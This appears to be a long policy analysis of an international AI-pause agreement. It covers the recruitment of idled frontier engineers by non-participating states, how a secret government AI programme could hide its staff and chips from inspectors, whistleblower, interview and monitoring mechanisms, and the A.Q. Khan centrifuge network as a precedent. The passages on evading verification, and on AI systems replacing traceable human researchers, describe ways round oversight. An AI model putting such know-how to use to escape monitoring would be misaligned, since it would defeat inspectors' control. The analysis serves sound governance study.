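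A full-time recruit received 3.5 million yuan (about $490,000) to start a laboratory, 1 to 1.5 million yuan to settle in, and 400,000 yuan a year on top of salary. Employers also had to find work for a foreign recruit's spouse or pay an equivalent local salary, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. Most people did not want to move permanently. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 participants, 73.5% had part-time posts, which came with a smaller research grant, an apartment and 30,000 yuan for each month in China.

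Part-time posts worried the American government more than full-time ones. Someone who emigrates takes what they know when they leave, but a part-timer can bring new knowledge every year and may set up a copy of their American laboratory. During a pause, an engineer who still served models at a frontier company, or helped to design inspections, could sell a non-participating state two months of advice a year while keeping their lawful job.

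American suspicion led China to merge several of these schemes under a new name in 2019. The main successor to Thousand Talents is Qiming, which the industry ministry oversees. Asia Business Daily's *China Secretly Strives to Secure Overseas Semiconductor Talent Amid US Pressure* reports bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home. Local governments add their own offers. One Shanghai district promises residency and up to a million yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Qingpu district launches six talent measures to power integrated industry development* (2026). Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* says that Beijing's city government has proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" for 1,000 scientists in AI and other fields. Strider sells intelligence about such programmes, so it has an interest in making them look threatening.

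In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young science and technology professionals. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer (*China to launch new type of visa for young science, technology professionals*, Science and Technology Daily, 2025). When China announced the visa, the immigration consultancy Fragomen could not tell whether its holders would be allowed to take a job.

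Chinese companies offer AI specialists far more money than the state does. Their best-paid specialists earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is fifty times the Thousand Talents salary supplement. A government that wanted frontier engineers would have to pay company rates or get a company to do so.

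### Schemes in the Gulf, Europe, Canada and Korea

The Gulf states can offer low taxes, long-term residence and, increasingly, chips. The United Arab Emirates has no personal income tax, and its golden visa lets scientists and other specialists live there for ten years without an employer's sponsorship. In November 2025 the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart.

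Several other governments created recruitment schemes in 2025, when cuts to American research budgets made scientists in the United States easier to recruit. Most of the schemes are open to scientists in any field. The headcounts for Canada, Britain and Korea are targets.

| Scheme | Offer | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand Talents, China | Post, laboratory, extra pay | Up to 5 million yuan at the start, for a full-time recruit | 7,000–8,000 by 2018 |
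| Qiming, China | Bonus, help with a home | 3–5 million yuan each | – |
| Golden visa, UAE | Ten years' residence | No grant | 158,000 in Dubai in 2023, in all categories |
| Choose Europe, EU | Research grants, with up to €2 million extra for people who move | €500 million for 2025–2027 | – |
| Canada's 2025 talent plan | Professorships, laboratories | C$1.7 billion | More than 1,000 |
| Global Talent Fund, UK | Research and relocation costs | £54 million over five years | 60–80 |
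| Brain to Korea | Research posts, easier visas | – | 2,000 by 2030 |

The Canadian budget comes to as much as C$1.7 million per person and the British one to roughly £770,000, most of it for research costs. Both countries would probably join a US-led agreement. Their schemes could then compete with non-participating states for idled engineers by offering them lawful research jobs.

### Who accepted China's offers

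Young Thousand Talents, a branch of Thousand Talents for scientists under 40, recruited about 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reported that foreigners could apply, but most recruits were Chinese-born.

Shi, Liu and Wang's *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful...?* (*Science*, 2023) compared 399 people who accepted an offer in the program's first four rounds with 73 who declined one. Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* summarises the results. Those who accepted had published 2.39 papers a year before the move, against 2.93 for those who declined. Their jobs differed more, with 14% of those who accepted holding a faculty post abroad, against 89% of those who declined. Those who declined also had about seven times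 as much grant money. China was attracting good scientists whose careers abroad had stalled, and very few who already ran their own laboratories.

Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early record who had stayed in academia abroad. The returnees went on to publish 27% more papers than their matches, and 144% more papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. Adjusting for funding and team size reduced the last-author advantage to about 40%. Matching cannot rule out that Chinese selectors picked people who were about to do well anyway. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain came from the money and assistants that the recruits received on arrival.

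An engineer who leads a pretraining team today resembles the scientists who declined, because she has a good position and plenty of resources. If a pause took those away, she would be more like the scientists who accepted. The Chinese results may therefore understate how many senior engineers would go, though those recruits were moving to their own country to do work that was legal everywhere.

Recruits also seem to improve the work of people around them. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a 2026 working paper on chemists, physicists and life scientists. The number who returned to China each year grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. When local scientists who already had foreign co-authors first published with a returnee, the quality of their work, measured by citations, rose by about 8% that year and 15% after three years.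 The émigré chemists in America had a similar effect. But both groups published openly, and the gains in China were weak in the life sciences, so the benefit evidently depended on the returnee's field and laboratory.

### How many of DeepSeek's authors had worked abroad

DeepSeek is the best test of whether a country needs foreign recruits to reach the frontier. In a Hoover Institution study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known employers or universities, 111 had never worked or studied outside China. Only 49 had ever been affiliated with an American institution, and 31 of those had stayed for a single year.

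In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the count to seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers hardly changed, at 53.5%. But only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had purely Chinese careers, so experience abroad may be more common among DeepSeek's most important staff than in the company as a whole.

These figures come from OpenAlex, a catalogue that matches papers to people automatically and can confuse researchers who share a name. Zegart and Johnston's list of current American employers includes a children's hospital and a drug company. They also count DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but according to published accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and built his fund in China. Such mistakes would mostly add false foreign ties, so the true share of purely Chinese careers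 is probably higher.

Even the real foreign ties were mostly to universities, which don't train frontier models. DeepSeek's researchers may have learned research methods in America, but few could have learned there how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing. The company worked that out using its own clusters and published research by others. A country with universities like China's could do the same, but few of the states likely to stay outside an agreement have them.

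### Where AI researchers work and move

China now employs more of the top AI researchers than the United States does, mainly because Chinese researchers increasingly stay at home. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports a study by the think tank Carnegie China, in which China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6% between 2022 and 2025 while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities lead the study's ranking of employers and that Europe lost ground. A ranking with universities at the top probably counts people who publish, and American frontier companies publish little about how they train their models. The ranking may therefore undercount the engineers whom a pause would idle.

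Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) still ranks the United States first for AI talent. But ThePrint notes that its counts come from Zeki, which tracks researchers outside China. The counts therefore cannot show whether the United States is ahead of China. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. More still arrive than leave, according to Fortune (2026).

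Few top Chinese AI researchers working in America have moved to China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. If idled engineers left for non-participating states at the rate these researchers moved to China, about 55 of the 3,300 would go each year, including two or three from a core group of 150. This is only a baseline. The rate could be higher because idled engineers would lack the frontier work that the researchers in the sample had, or lower because the ten who moved to China were going home.

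Scientists with no tie to a country are much harder to attract. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), even though China had spent two years offering visas and generous grants. A non-participating state would therefore probably start with its own emigrants. Visa rules and security reviews have made moves between China and America less certain. Students and mid-career engineers may move less as a result, while elite researchers may still have the contacts and money to move, according to ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). This core group would be the hardest to keep in place with such restrictions.

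### Would a few recruits be enough?

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft agreement, argues that because so few researchers can advance frontier AI, "even a few" who relocated would give programmes outside the agreement "disproportionate capability". Member governments would also lose expertise to less cautious states, and a member that wanted to cheat could move its research to a country without inspectors.

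Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers who went back to China, shows how much one person can do with funding and a large team. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and it credited 168 people on Kimi K2.

DeepSeek's staff list gives a similar idea of the team a recruit would need. Zegart and Johnston count 148 people in research and engineering on DeepSeek-V3, plus 30 who labelled data. Ten experienced recruits would make up about 7% of such an engineering team. DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1, its first well-known reasoning model, and ten recruits could fill more than half of those places. A few recruits could therefore provide most of the leadership if the state could find well over a hundred competent engineers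 to work under them. The state would need fewer engineers if it had access to AI models that write code well.

The number of chips needed can be estimated from the same model, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. The table scales this up, assuming that larger clusters work equally well and that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

| Chips | Run the size of DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 operations) | Run of 10^26 operations | Power |
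|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 57 days | 5 years | 3 megawatts |
| 20,000 | 6 days | 6 months | 30 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 6 weeks | 150 megawatts |

Most 2026 Claude models needed less than 10^26 operations, so 20,000 chips running for half a year might be enough to train a model close to the present frontier. Electricity would not stop many states, since the 30 megawatts needed is the output of a small power station. But the table covers only the final run, and a team also needs chips for the experiments before it. DeepSeek's cost estimate of about $6 million also covered only the final run, and Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true cost nearer half a billion dollars.

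MIRI's main answer to talent flight is to keep chips from states outside the agreement. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every advanced AI chip, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States, China and their allies all joined, MIRI thinks anyone else would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art hardware. That would cut off new supplies, but by Stanford HAI's count, the world already had computing power equal to 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. A state that obtained one in 850 of these would have its 20,000. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for inspectors to follow, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

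MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make them more expensive for other states to hire. Matching the top Chinese salary of $2.78 million for a core group of 150 would cost about $420 million a year, which the United States and China could easily afford. But a rich state could outbid them for a handful of people. 20,000 H100 chips would cost about $625 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, and hiring ten engineers at the top Chinese salary would add less than 5% to that in a year.

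### Three kinds of non-participating state

| State | What it could offer | What it would lack | What ten experienced recruits could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, with chips | Frontier training, high pay, residence | Experienced leaders, perhaps engineers | A frontier model within a year or two |
| Rich, without chips | High pay, freedom to do restricted research | A cluster for large runs | More efficient methods, tested at small scale |
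| Sanctioned | A return home, for its emigrants | Chips, money that recruits can use abroad | Better use of smuggled or ageing chips |

MIRI's argument best fits a rich state with chips, because it would mainly lack people. The Emirates could become such a state if they stayed out of the agreement. In 2023 a government institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, a language model that took nearly 4 × 10^24 operations, about four times the draft's ceiling. The institute rented the chips from Amazon, and the agreement would forbid such rentals. But if G42 received all 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved, and each did the work of two H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about eight weeks. MIRI expects a non-participating state's chips to wear out or become obsolete, but that takes years, so it would not prevent an eight-week run.

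MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large number of chips join the agreement, and notes that most of these countries depend heavily on trade with the United States or China. The Gulf states also rely on American suppliers for maintenance, software and new chips. If they stayed out, they would give up a great deal for one generation of models, so persuading their governments to sign may be the easiest way to keep engineers from moving there.

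A rich state without chips could pay the same salaries but would struggle to attract people who wanted to work on large models. It could still host restricted research. Since many new methods need only a handful of chips, a small laboratory could make useful discoveries and sell them to a state with a cluster. MIRI accepts that better algorithms might eventually offset the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years. Recruits who knew the frontier companies' unpublished methods would shorten that time.

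Sanctioned states would have the most trouble recruiting. Russia has companies that train their own language models, such as Sber and Yandex, so it would not have to start from nothing. But its official pay for foreign researchers is low. According to the National Academies, ITMO University in St Petersburg advertises fellowships at 200,000 roubles a month. That is about $27,000 a year, less than a tenth of the base salary at Jane Street. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, a graduate university near Moscow, after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A recruit might be unable to send money home or travel freely, and could face arrest in any country that enforced the agreement.

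Even so, poverty and isolation do not rule out a successful programme. North Korea, which MIRI cites as a precedent for how the world might treat a state that defied the agreement, built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. It relied mainly on its own scientists, with some foreign help. A sanctioned state that trained its own engineers might need only one or two experienced outsiders, and it could look for part-time advisers who never had to move there.

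## Could a government staff a secret AI programme without being noticed?

A government that had joined the agreement could not openly recruit frontier engineers. It would have to hire them in secret, keep them quiet for years and explain why they had no ordinary job. A small team might well stay hidden for a year or two. A programme with hundreds of staff would be much less likely to stay hidden for a decade, unless AI systems did most of the work.

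### Who would know

By Zegart and Johnston's count, DeepSeek needed 148 researchers and engineers for V3. A covert programme of that size would also need people to buy and install chips, run the power supply and guard the building, and officials to approve the funding. Most of these people would not need to know the programme's purpose. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, few of whom knew they were helping to make an atomic bomb. But relatives and old colleagues notice when someone moves away and stops talking about work, so the people with some clue about the programme would outnumber its engineers.

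A pause would make these engineers easier to hire, since a government could offer them the kind of work they did before and protection from prosecution. But it would also make their disappearance more noticeable. Today, an engineer who leaves a frontier company without naming a new employer attracts little attention, because people starting companies often work quietly for months. Under a pause agreement, other governments would have a reason to track where such engineers went.

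### What Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov detected a secret weapons programme because its scientists had stopped publishing. He and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early that year, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how Western physicists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading nuclear physicists in America and Britain had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

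He was right, and he had worked it out about eight months before the first reactor ran. But he could not tell from the silence where the work was or how far it had got. Soviet spies in Britain had also reported on the bomb project by then, so the letter was not Stalin's only evidence, and historians disagree about how much it mattered.

Flyorov noticed the silence by chance, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, now collects and analyses published research systematically. Scher thinks AI inspectors could easily do the same, though it would probably work less well for AI. Flyorov could notice that physicists had stopped publishing because they normally did publish, whereas frontier AI companies already reveal little about how they train their models. An agreement that banned publishing restricted research would also stop honest researchers from publishing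 it, so silence would be weaker evidence of a secret programme.

Tracking where engineers work would be a better way to detect a secret programme than tracking what they publish. Suppose that one in ten of the 3,300 idled engineers, or 330 people, dropped out of sight for innocent reasons, such as illness, a new baby or a start-up that had not launched. If a covert programme had hired another 150, they would make up nearly a third of the 480 missing. A list of those missing would be useful to an investigator, especially if many of them had once worked on the same team.

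Checking a list of frontier engineers for people who have gone missing would reveal a secret programme only if the list included the programme's staff. DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates, few of whom would have been on anyone's version of such a list in 2022. The check also wouldn't detect a reserve team working openly in a government testing laboratory, because its members would not be missing.

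### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce a ban on AI research. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, would prevent violations rather than reveal them.

| Target | Number | Those that work through people |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, searches, lie detection, sting operations, orders from leaders |
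| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, signed statements by staff, monitoring of work computers, review of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | None directly; inspectors check what the chips are doing |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Stopping staff from leaking unpublished methods |

He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most likely to expose a covert project. Governments could also start using both immediately, whereas much of the technology for monitoring chips still needs development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had similarly judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective and could verify many kinds of claim.

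Scher proposes offering whistleblowers secure and anonymous channels, money, and asylum that extends to their families. He models the payments on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state programme would pay no penalties, so the agreement's members would have to fund the rewards themselves. They could afford large rewards, since $50 million is less than a tenth of the $625 million that 20,000 H100s would cost.

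Legal protection would be harder to arrange. An American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified programme would normally be committing a serious crime, and so would a Chinese engineer who told Americans. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, recommends protections that let employees credibly vouch for their employers' claims. Inspectors would have little reason to believe an employee who would go to prison for contradicting her employer. Each government would therefore have to legalise reports to foreign inspectors in advance, and informants would still need somewhere to flee if their government went back on its commitment.

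The more insiders a programme has, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. If each of *N* insiders has the same chance *p* of reporting the programme in any year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). The rates in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for a programme like this.

| Insiders | Yearly chance that each reports | At least one report in a year | In ten years |
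|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |

Rewards and asylum would be worth offering if they moved people from the lower rate to the higher one. But a government would choose staff it considered loyal and have them watch each other, so the real rate might be lower still. Intelligence agencies also receive many false reports and might not believe a true one.

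Scher suggests that heads of government publicly call secret AI work a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He cites James Schlesinger, who as CIA director in 1973 told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Their replies filled about 700 pages, so insiders evidently will report abuses when the person in charge asks. But these employees were reporting to their own director, and a leader who had approved a covert programme would not want to ask.

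Inspectors could interview researchers about what they had worked on since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Ten interviewers who each saw two people a day could meet all 3,300 idled engineers in 165 working days, or about eight months. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. But that official could also frighten the researcher into silence, a problem UN inspectors encountered in Iraq.

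Lie detectors would not reliably reveal who works for a covert programme. The CIA and the NSA give all their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests screen people reliably. Suppose a test caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. If 5,000 researchers took it and 100 of them worked for a covert programme, it would flag 80 of those 100 and 490 of the others. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as proof.

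**Intelligence.** Spies can recruit members of a programme or people close to them, and intercept their messages. Financial records can show that someone is renting chips or hiring. The arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference with that monitoring. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing, so that the United States would not depend entirely on inspections China had agreed to.

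Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips, and only chips and data centres leave a noticeable physical trace. A uranium plant, by contrast, is large and hard to disguise. Monitoring a pause would therefore have to rely more on intelligence about people than nuclear arms control did.

**Searches and stings.** An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could authorise searches of offices and computers. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so a search of the right place would probably find evidence. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a similar power to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever used it. A whistleblower's tip would be of little use if governments were equally reluctant to act on it. Scher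 also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters to catch people willing to join an illegal project. These might be most useful as a deterrent, because engineers could not be sure that a real offer was genuine.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors stationed the same way at OpenAI or DeepSeek would mainly check that the company was not doing restricted research, but they would also notice if half of an infrastructure team resigned in the same month. Scher would also have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no such research was under way. He expects these statements to be cheap but useless against a highly competent adversary.

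He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative, and it depends on how credible enforcement is. The estimate fits companies and lone researchers better than a state programme, whose staff would have little to fear from their own police. If a government hired most of the people still willing to break the ban, the remaining effort could be concentrated in one place.

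### Plan A's estimate that a covert project would fail

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed public estimate of what a covert project could do. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, locate the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two countries could track down about 98.5% of existing chips.

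A supplement on covert projects considers how much AI computing power China could hide if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. Its estimate, quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research, is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming American officials did their job well. The median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents. The covert Chinese project in the scenario has fewer, about 500,000 out of 200 million worldwide.

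The forecasters expect such a project to be slow. They estimate that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow AI's self-improvement about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million chips do AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, the project would advance about 60 times more slowly than an effort using all those research chips. That is a long extrapolation, but it helps explain why Alexander reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

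To succeed, a secret project would have to stay hidden and advance quickly enough. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog quoted a passage in which the forecasters put the chance of both at "less than 10% in this particular scenario" and concluded that a covert project would not be worth attempting. The reader disagreed, arguing that China might sign the deal mainly to slow America down while running a covert project. That is a good reason to think China might try, but it does not make the project more likely to succeed.

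The forecasters say their team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. Critics raise three further problems.

One question is whether governments could find nearly all the chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the plan, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that owners could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

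Past smuggling gives Friedman some support. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 4% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide, well above the 1.4% at the top of the supplement's range. But evading American export controls is different from evading inspectors inside China, and many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that their owners would declare. The median estimate would also be only a third of one per cent of the 200 million chips the scenario assumes for 2029.

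A second problem is that secrecy about research could help a government that wanted to cheat. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader wanted Plan A to restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to place Chinese officials permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient new method and could each run it in secret. The first replied that the restrictions would still gain time. Plan A instead makes research public. Covert projects would therefore learn the new methods, but Plan A would give lawful projects far more chips to try to keep the covert ones behind.

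The third problem matters most for a pause, because under Plan A lawful companies keep improving their models and a covert project has to catch up with them. Under a full halt, lawful models would stop improving, and even a slow covert project could overtake them. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives this risk as one of the plan's two main reasons for rejecting a permanent pause, since the longer a pause lasts, the more likely somebody is to build superintelligence secretly. The estimate of less than 10% therefore does not apply to an agreement like the Scher draft.

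The supplement's range of 0.1% to 1.4% equals about 17,000 to 240,000 of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. About 20,000 could train a model close to today's frontier in half a year, so a covert programme might have nearly enough for one such run even if inspectors found 99.9% of the chips. To stop it, other governments would probably need to find its people or deny it a competent team.

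### When AI systems do the research

Tracking people can reveal a covert programme only if the programme needs people. Scher argues that such a programme needs both experts and chips until AI models can do most AI research, and only chips after that. Models have no families, bank accounts or former colleagues through which investigators could trace them, and anyone with a model's file can copy it.

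Under the reporting formula, if 150 insiders each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report in ten years is 78%. If AI did nine tenths of the work and only 15 insiders remained, the chance would be 14%. It would be lower still if the AI worked quickly enough to shorten the programme. However, guards, electricians and officials would still know something, so the number of insiders would not fall as far as the number of researchers.

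Inspectors could monitor the models instead. Scher points out that people have fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers. But inspectors could check what users ask a model to do only on chips they could monitor, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Scher also suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of training data. It is too late to prevent the models that, as of 2026, already write most of Anthropic's code, although governments could still try to stop those models' files from spreading.

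Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of training AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. In 2024, they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time, given a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. Such training would help only if a government could not remove the refusal from its own copy of the model.

Plan A is more hopeful about two technologies that do not yet work well enough: an AI inspector that reports only violations, and a reliable lie detector. A good lie detector would make a small programme much harder to hide, because inspectors could ask a few senior officials whether it existed. By 2040 in the scenario, such tools have made governments very confident that no covert project remains.

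### Monitoring researchers without persecuting them

A reliable lie detector would also be useful to a secret police force. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger and wants the technology developed openly, so that no single government or company can control it. Simpler methods carry the same risk. A register of the jobs, travel and finances of people who can train frontier models would let a government watch a few thousand people who had committed no crime, including some critics of that government or of the agreement.

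Scher warns that states could misuse his mechanisms to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or expand surveillance. He regards whistleblower programmes as minimally invasive, because nobody is watched unless an informant comes forward. Some of his other proposals are much more invasive. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers, or require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones.

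Many leading AI researchers in America took their first degrees in China, so investigators would probably scrutinise them more closely than others. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies, but it also led to charges against academics. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the initiative after acknowledging that it had fed a perception of bias. A list of suspects based on who had dropped out of public view could easily repeat these problems, since someone who had just left a job and kept in touch with family in Shanghai would fit the pattern.

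One reader of Plan A objected that real-time monitoring of all computing by the American and Chinese governments was at least as frightening as superintelligence. Alexander concedes that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and prefers a plan that ends before they become necessary. A supporter of a long pause could answer that its rules would directly affect a few thousand specialists, far fewer than existing surveillance programmes do. That answer gets weaker as training becomes cheaper, because more people become able to do it and the register would have to grow.

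Governments could limit the damage by starting with the least intrusive methods. Rewards, asylum and voluntary interviews do not require a file on every researcher. Software could check company code and pass only suspected violations to a human inspector, as Scher proposes. The law could require a judge's approval for searches, require records to be deleted after a fixed period, and forbid their use for any other purpose. But China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so foreign inspectors could not count on them to enforce such limits.

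Heavy surveillance could also backfire, because an engineer who resented the interviews and the monitoring software on her computer might move to a non-participating state.

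## How much could one engineer spread, judging by the A.Q. Khan network?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left the Netherlands in 1975 with secret designs for gas centrifuges, helped Pakistan enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. David Albright, in *Peddling Peril*, called this "history's most dangerous act of nuclear espionage". But Khan's customers had such different results that scholars still disagree about how much he helped them, and one argues that he slowed them down.

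A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 move towards the wall, leaving a higher proportion of the lighter uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine separates the two only a little, so a plant passes the gas through a cascade of hundreds or thousands of centrifuges until it contains enough uranium-235 for reactor fuel or a bomb. Wood, Glaser and Kemp write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that the technology is particularly well suited to acquiring a first nuclear weapon.

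### From Amsterdam to Kahuta

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Within a week he visited Urenco's plant at Almelo, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). He had no clearance to enter, but his employers let him go back many times. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Later that year he spent 16 days alone with German documents on two advanced centrifuges, which he had been assigned to translate into Dutch.

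Khan flew to Pakistan on 15 December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The list of companies may have been as valuable as the blueprints, because Pakistan could not yet make many of the parts. Pakistani buyers used embassies in Europe as offices and paid up to 50% above the market price (Fitzpatrick, 2007, *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*). When governments tightened controls on complete units, Pakistan bought components instead, and then unfinished parts and the machine tools to finish them.

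Khan also needed an organisation. He first worked under the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission but quarrelled with it, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, which built its plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. He wrote to dozens of Pakistani scientists abroad to recruit them. One of them, Aziz Khan, turned down the job but sent scientific literature and spent his vacations training young engineers at the laboratory, according to letters described in The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. China later offered similar part-time posts under Thousand Talents.

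The laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan fled. It did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s.

Pakistan had many sources of expertise besides Khan. The American Atoms for Peace programme had trained roughly 500 Pakistani scientists and engineers, according to Quwa's *Pulse Check Season 1, Episode 7*. According to Carnegie Endowment (2010), China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, Khan's rival, developed the first generation of weapons. Pakistan had also started ordering centrifuge parts from Urenco's suppliers four months before Khan left the Netherlands. Khan probably saved Pakistan years of work on enrichment, but nobody can separate his contribution from the others.

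### What the buyers received and what they built

In the 1980s Khan's laboratory moved from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the P-2, which could spin twice as fast. That left him with a stock of old parts to sell. He also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, while Western intelligence services thought he was still buying only for Pakistan.

| Buyer | What the network supplied | What the buyer achieved |
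|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 1987 | Drawings and sample parts, then reportedly more than 2,000 components | A working cascade in 2006; about 3,800 machines running by September 2008 |
| Libya, mainly from 1997 | 20 complete P-1s, parts for 200 more, large shipments of P-2 parts, documents on bomb design | One successful test of a single machine by October 2000; no complete cascade |
| North Korea, from about 1997 | Old machines and drawings, though the evidence is thin | Its own version of the P-2, probably made at home by 2009 |

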